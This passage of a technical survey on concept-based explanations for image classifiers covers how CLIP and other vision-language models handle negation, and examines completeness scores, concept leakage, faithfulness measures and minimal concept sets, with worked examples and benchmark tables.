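With $r = 0.25$, evidence of 0.30 for a toaster gives "no toaster" a score of 0.20, and evidence of 0.18 gives it 0.32. A second version sets the reference by comparing the objects named in all four options. The table shows percentage accuracy on NegBench's questions about COCO photographs, grouped by the type of correct answer.

| Method, using OpenAI's CLIP | Affirmative | Mixed | Denial only | Overall |
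|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 69.1 | 39.3 | 6.8 | 39.3 |
| Fine-tuned on negated captions by Alhamoud and colleagues | 73.1 | 54.7 | 33.2 | 54.2 |
| Pokhrel and colleagues, fixed reference | 76.8 | 65.8 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
| Pokhrel and colleagues, reference from the options | 76.6 | 75.5 | 84.5 | 78.7 |

With a version of CLIP trained on a different dataset, the second method raised overall accuracy from 24.8% to 82.4%. Part of this gain depends on having access to the competing answers, and accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 16 points with six or eight options instead of four. An image search has no competing captions, so only the fixed reference is available. With that reference, the right image came first in 33.3% of denial searches on COCO, up from 25.0%.

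These results suggest that CLIP represented the image adequately and that the problem was how it processed the caption. The reflected score still measures weak evidence of presence rather than evidence of absence. As Pokhrel and colleagues acknowledge, a toaster may be present but small, hidden behind a kettle or unrecognised. They also note that detecting objects is not enough to verify other kinds of negation. For example, detecting a bowl and a fruit does not show whether the fruit is in the bowl.

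Several concept explanation methods use CLIP to score or name concepts. If a designer added "no spout" to one of their vocabularies, CLIP might well score it highly for jugs. It is safer to keep the concept "spout" and allow it a negative weight, like the one for "building" in the "golf course" formula.

### Negated questions and prompts

Models that answer questions in words do better than CLIP alone but still make this kind of mistake. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) turned existing questions about images into negated ones with two possible answers, such as "Who did not write this book?" The best of 20 models, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% on the original questions to 72.7% on the negated ones. People scored 89% on a sample of 100. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that newer models with only about 8 billion parameters do about as well as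 Qwen2-VL-72B, with LLaVA-OneVision2 scoring 73.2% and Qwen3-VL 70.6%. A short hint about how to handle the type of question raised these scores to 76.3% and 75.5%.

Many of these questions test language more than vision, because a model that can answer the original question only has to choose the other option. When Cai and colleagues gave models that rule, some improved, but the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL fell from 51.0% to 29.8%.

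*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested recent commercial models without giving them answer options. Each model answered a set of questions, then answered negated versions of the ones it had got right. On two sets of questions about images, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 39% and 43% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 26% and 31% of the time. Both developers have stronger models, which may do better. In the open models that the paper examined internally, the negation suppresses the original answer and promotes a favoured alternative. The suppression is more likely to fail when the model was confident in the original answer, just as a strong handle signal could outweigh a weak spout signal in the mug neuron.

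Image generators also have trouble with negation. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven generators on matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Nine did worse on the negated prompts. For colour, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. A generator that picked a colour at random would usually avoid red, so mentioning the colour seems to have made it more likely to appear. In 41.5% of the failed requirements across the benchmark, the image showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out. The test did not include closed commercial generators such as OpenAI's. A researcher who asks a generator for "a jug with no spout" to see whether a classifier answers "mug" should check that the spout is gone before interpreting the score.

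## How to test whether a set of concepts is enough

If an analyst leaves "spout" out of a vocabulary, the explanations of mugs will still look complete. Nobody can list in advance everything a classifier might use, so researchers need a way to detect that something is missing without knowing what it is. They usually discard everything except the concept scores and measure how much of the classifier's accuracy remains.

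### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a completeness score:

$$\eta = \frac{a_{\text{concepts}} - a_{\text{chance}}}{a_{\text{model}} - a_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{model}}$ is the model's accuracy, $a_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy obtainable from the concept scores alone, and $a_{\text{chance}}$ is the accuracy of guessing. If the three are 90%, 74% and 10%, the score is $(74 - 10)/(90 - 10) = 0.8$.

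To find $a_{\text{concepts}}$, Yeh and colleagues train a small network $g$ to turn the concept scores back into activations, then run those through the model's remaining layers. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) points out that training $g$ can take a long time and proposes a measure that doesn't require this training.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, can also divide the score among the concepts. Each concept's share is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the concepts could be added. If "wheel" alone scores 0.5, "handlebar" alone scores 0.4 and the two together score 0.8, then "wheel" adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Its share is the average, 0.45, which leaves 0.35 for "handlebar".

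A low score usually means that the vocabulary is missing something, although $g$ may simply have trained badly. A high score is harder to interpret, because the score measures how often the concepts lead to the correct label, not how often they lead to the model's answer. In the example above, the concepts and the model could agree on as few as 64% of the images or as many as 84%, depending on how often they make the same mistakes.

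The network $g$ also receives information about where each concept appears. In a VGG16 layer with 7-by-7 maps, it gets a separate score for each concept at each of the 49 positions, so ten parts produce 490 numbers. It could use these to compute the arrangement, size and perhaps number of the parts. A vocabulary of parts could therefore score highly on both assembled and dismantled bicycles even though none of its entries describes arrangement. Averaging each concept over the 49 positions before training $g$ would give a fairer test of the list that a reader sees.

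### Concept leakage

An incomplete vocabulary can also look complete because the exact values of the scores carry extra information, a problem called concept leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained one network to output two scores, "is 4" and "is 5", and a second network to decide from these scores alone whether the digit was odd or even. None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so both concepts were always absent and were useless for the task. The second network was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

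Scores of 0.01 and 0.03 would both mean "not a 4", but the difference between them gives some information about the digit's shape. The "is 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images vary most, and that direction alone correctly predicts whether a digit is odd or even 86% of the time.

A second experiment is closer to the problem of a missing concept. The label was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the concepts covered only the first two. The true concept values determine the label when they agree but give no information about it when they differ, so the best possible accuracy is 75%, a completeness score of 0.5 relative to a perfect model. But a bottleneck model with decimal scores, trained on the concepts and the label together, had a ROC-AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network that used the true values, because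 its two scores also contained information about the third number.

Rounding each score to 0 or 1, as in the "hard" bottlenecks described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), removes much of the leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), decimal scores gave high accuracy on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label, and rounding lowered the accuracy to about 50%, as it should. But rounding does not remove all of it, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the digit images.

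Completeness is worth computing twice, once with decimal scores and once with rounded ones. If rounding lowers it from 0.95 to 0.60, much of it depended on the decimals. Some of that drop may come from discarding legitimate information, since a score of 0.6 for a wheel half hidden by a hedge reflects real doubt.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) observes that leakage is easy to overlook because it doesn't reduce accuracy. The paper's leakage score compares how well the learned concept values predict the label with how well the true ones do. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues estimate the extra information directly. They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data.

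A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* applied two leakage measures to four kinds of bottleneck model. One of them, ECBM, scored 0.0017 and 0.0000, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is worth having, because real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A bottleneck model designed to limit leakage reached 47.6% accuracy on the photographs of 200 bird species with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 extra unlabelled values beside the same concepts reached 73.3%. This second model predicted the concepts about as well as the first, and correcting its concept predictions still improved its answers.

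This worked because training penalised wrong answers on images whose concepts had all been corrected, which pushed the model to use the concepts as well as the extra values. The two models also weighted the concepts similarly. On average, they shared 4.3 of their five most important entries for each species, about as many as two training runs of the low-leakage model shared. Without the penalty, they shared only 2.0.

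This is a good argument for using the leaky model, but not for treating the 22 concepts as a full explanation of it. With the leaky model as the reference, the other model's accuracy corresponds to a completeness score of about 0.65. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but replies that a model without leakage would explain no more with the same concepts and would be much less accurate.

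### When random concepts pass the test

The network $g$ is another weak point. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should be no more complicated than a calculation the reader could do. A reader can add up the importances of five concepts but can't run a network with a million parameters.

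Their own surrogate is a weighted sum. For class $i$, it predicts the score

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, s_{ik}$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the strength of concept $k$ in the image and $\alpha_{ik}$ is its importance for the class. After converting the scores to probabilities, they measure the error over all the classes:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes and the surrogate assigns them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2. The largest possible error is 1.

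Kumar and Ahuja checked this measure and the completeness surrogate on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects. For the perfect explanation, they took the network's own last layer and split its weights into concept directions and importances. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the directions as well.

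| Explanation | Completeness surrogate, same top answer as the model | Weighted sum, same top answer | Weighted sum, probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importances | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

The completeness surrogate did far better with random concepts than with perfect ones. The lower score for the perfect concepts probably reflects a failure in training $g$, since the concept strengths contained everything needed to reproduce the answers. The result for random concepts is more worrying, because it means that meaningless concepts can score highly.

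The middle row shows why matching the top answer is a weak test. The weighted sum usually picked the right class, but its probabilities were almost entirely wrong. This could happen if the model gave one class a probability of 95% while the weighted sum gave all classes nearly equal probabilities, with the same class slightly ahead. Fidelity scores that count only matching classifications, including CoReX's, would not detect this difference.

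The check favours the weighted sum, which has the same form as the network's last layer and so was bound to reproduce it exactly. It shows that the measure gives sensible results in simple cases, but not that it is the best one. Kumar and Ahuja also note that it applies only to the final layer.

They then tested seven methods that find concepts without labels, allowing each five concepts per class.

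| Method | How it finds concepts | Same top answer | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | singular value decomposition | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP (Yeh and colleagues) | maximising completeness | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | repeated matrix factorisation | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | matrix factorisation | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD | subspaces instead of single directions | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | subspaces, with the help of a segmentation model | 99.7% | 0.384 |
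| Sparse autoencoder | sparse dictionary | 99.2% | 0.195 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. Even ConceptSHAP, which chooses its concepts to maximise completeness, did badly without $g$. Kumar and Ahuja attribute part of the error in the other methods, except the sparse autoencoder, to finding each class's concepts only on images of that class. The concepts for "teapot" may then describe a photograph of a chair badly, which distorts the chair's "teapot" score. Adding concepts often didn't help, and only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off.

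A large error in a weighted sum doesn't show that a relation is missing. If the sum has a large error on rearranged bicycles, someone still has to work out that the arrangement is the reason and add an entry for it.

### Minimal sets of concepts

Another way to test a vocabulary is to erase concepts from the model's activations and see whether its answer changes. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, from May 2026, does this for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the answer when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the answer.

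Suppose a classifier outputs "bicycle" if it detects a frame and either a wheel or a handlebar, and its input is a photograph that shows all three.

| Type | Minimal sets |
|---|---|
| Abductive | {frame, wheel}, {frame, handlebar} |
| Contrastive | {frame}, {wheel, handlebar} |

Erasing one concept at a time would identify only the frame, because the wheel and the handlebar can stand in for each other.

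The method uses CLIP's text encoder to turn words into directions, so it doesn't need labelled images. A linear map carries the classifier's activations into CLIP's space, where one of three procedures erases the chosen concepts, and another map carries the result back to the classifier's last layer. In the simplest case, where the concept directions are perpendicular and have length 1, erasing concept $c$ from the vector $z$ gives

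$$z' = z - (c \cdot z)\,c$$

300 concepts form far too many sets to try them all, so the search relies on the assumption that restoring an erased concept never changes an answer that had been preserved. In the researchers' tests on their abductive explanations, this held in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the model and the class. It can fail when the image contains evidence against the answer. For example, if a photograph shows a mug beside a jug, restoring "spout" could change the answer from "mug" to "jug". The researchers prove that minimal contrastive sets do not depend on this assumption.

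Some of the explanations are sensible. For cars that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, keeping only "taxi" preserved the answer in 86% of the images. Other explanations make little sense. For a VGG19 that classifies satellite images, keeping only "modest" preserved the answer for 96% of the images of annual crops, and keeping only "jacket" did so for 88%. The network seems unlikely to be detecting jackets in fields. The word's direction probably overlaps with something else that the network uses, so erasing a concept can have a real effect even when the concept's name is wrong.

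The paper also directly tests whether a vocabulary is large enough. It erases every concept at once and counts the images for which the classifier's answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the classifier must have enough evidence outside the vocabulary. With 150 concepts and CLIP as the classifier, the answer changed for at least 75% of the images under all three erasure procedures. With 50 concepts, one procedure still changed the answer for 87.5% of the images, but the other two changed it for less than 50%.

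This test is good at exposing a vocabulary that is too small, but passing it is weaker evidence that the vocabulary is large enough. CLIP's vectors here have 512 numbers, so erasing 512 independent directions would leave nothing, whatever words they stood for, and erasing 150 already removes a large part of the space. A fair control would erase the same number of random directions and check that fewer answers change.

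### Removing pixels and removing concepts

Removing a concept from a photograph does not always remove it from the activations. In the work on minimal sets, researchers chose concepts that had changed the classifier's answer when erased from the activations, and used an image generator to edit them out of the pictures. They removed the sea and the freight from pictures of ships, for example, and the antlers and the wildlife setting from pictures of deer. The classifiers still gave 96% of the edited images their original class. The removed concepts were still positively present in the activations, and the researchers suggest that the encoders inferred them from the rest of the picture.

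The encoder may well infer water from a ship, or the direction for "sea" might respond to ships themselves because captions often mention the two together. Either way, deleting the region didn't remove the concept as the method measures it.

In any test that deletes regions, the classifier may still detect a concept after its pixels are gone. If the score stays high after the sea is deleted, the classifier did not need those pixels, but it may still have used its internal "sea" signal. Researchers can check by measuring the concept's strength before and after the edit. If the strength barely falls, the edit has not tested the concept. In the isolation audit of part-based classifiers, much of the evidence credited to a part similarly remained after its pixels were removed.

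Kumar and Ahuja object that deleting a concept inside the model by setting it to zero may not remove it completely, may disturb other concepts, and may produce activations unlike those of any real image. A network's response to such activations is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applies a deletion test to a model whose concept contributions add up exactly to each class score. Deleting concepts in the order of these contributions lowered the score faster than deleting them in other orders. This supports the ranking, although the objection about unusual activations still applies.

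Synthetic images allow cleaner deletions. FunnyBirds, a dataset that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, consists of computer-generated birds with removable parts. Rendering a bird without its beak leaves no blurred patch or grey square for the classifier to react to, so researchers can compare the drop in the classifier's score with the importance an explanation gave the beak. The classifier may still infer the missing beak from the tail if the two always occur together. Testing whether the arrangement of parts matters would require moving the beak rather than removing it.

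### The price of a richer vocabulary

Adding relations to a vocabulary may raise its completeness, but it also gives a search many more chances to find a statement that fits by accident. Ten parts and five directed relations, such as "above" and "left of", produce $10 \times 9 \times 5 = 450$ statements.

Suppose the 450 statements are unrelated to the classifier's output, and each has an even chance of being true of any given image. An analyst has ten images, and the classifier called five of them "bicycle". A statement fits perfectly if it is true of those five and false of the other five, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The expected number of perfect fits among the 450 is therefore about 0.44.

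Rules that join two statements with "and" are much worse. There are 101,025 possible pairs, and each is true of a given image with a probability of one quarter. The expected number of perfect fits is

$$101{,}025 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^5 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^5 \approx 23$$

This is only a rough guide, because real relations are not independent. For example, "the saddle is above the pedal" rules out "the pedal is above the saddle". Even so, an analyst with ten images could easily find a convincing but meaningless rule.

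The obvious remedy is to test the rules on new images. On ten more images with the same mix of answers, the expected number of these 23 rules that still fit is about 0.005. The new images must not be used to choose the rule, because an analyst who tries hundreds of rules on them and reports the best one will have the same problem again.

The work on minimal sets used two such checks. The researchers first split the images randomly into two halves and found that the most frequent explanations from each half overlapped in most cases. They also mixed in images of other classes and mistakes. Individual explanations then covered a smaller share of the images, which suggests that they were specific to the behaviour they described.

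Neither check can show whether the classifier uses a rule that would fit the images anyway, such as "the eyes are above the mouth" for ordinary faces. A relation that holds on new images still needs to be tested with an edit that rearranges the parts without removing them, such as moving the saddle below the pedal, and a control edit that moves both parts together.

### Whether the explanations help people

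Even a complete explanation is little use if it is too long to follow. According to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* recommends using at most 32 concepts, based on its user study. The largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16, and accuracy was highest with at most eight. The vocabulary can still contain hundreds of concepts if each explanation uses only a few, as most of the minimal sets do.

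Many studies ask people to rate explanations rather than use them. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had 38 volunteers rate the interpretability of concepts on a five-point scale, and FaCT's concepts scored much higher than the raw channels of a similar network. Adding heatmaps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. Some of these concepts, such as upward-facing curves, were hard to recognise from the example images alone.

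Ratings and rankings, such as the ranking bird experts gave CoReX's explanations, don't measure whether someone can predict what the model will do. Participants in the pilot study of IsoPartFormer were asked to make such predictions, but the explanations they saw didn't describe where the parts were.

A better study of relational explanations would give one group a list of parts and another group the same list with relations. Both groups would predict the classifier's answers on new images, including some with the same parts rearranged. If the relations are faithful, the second group should do better on the rearranged images. If the classifier ignores arrangement, the relations should make that group's predictions worse, even if its members rate the explanation more highly.
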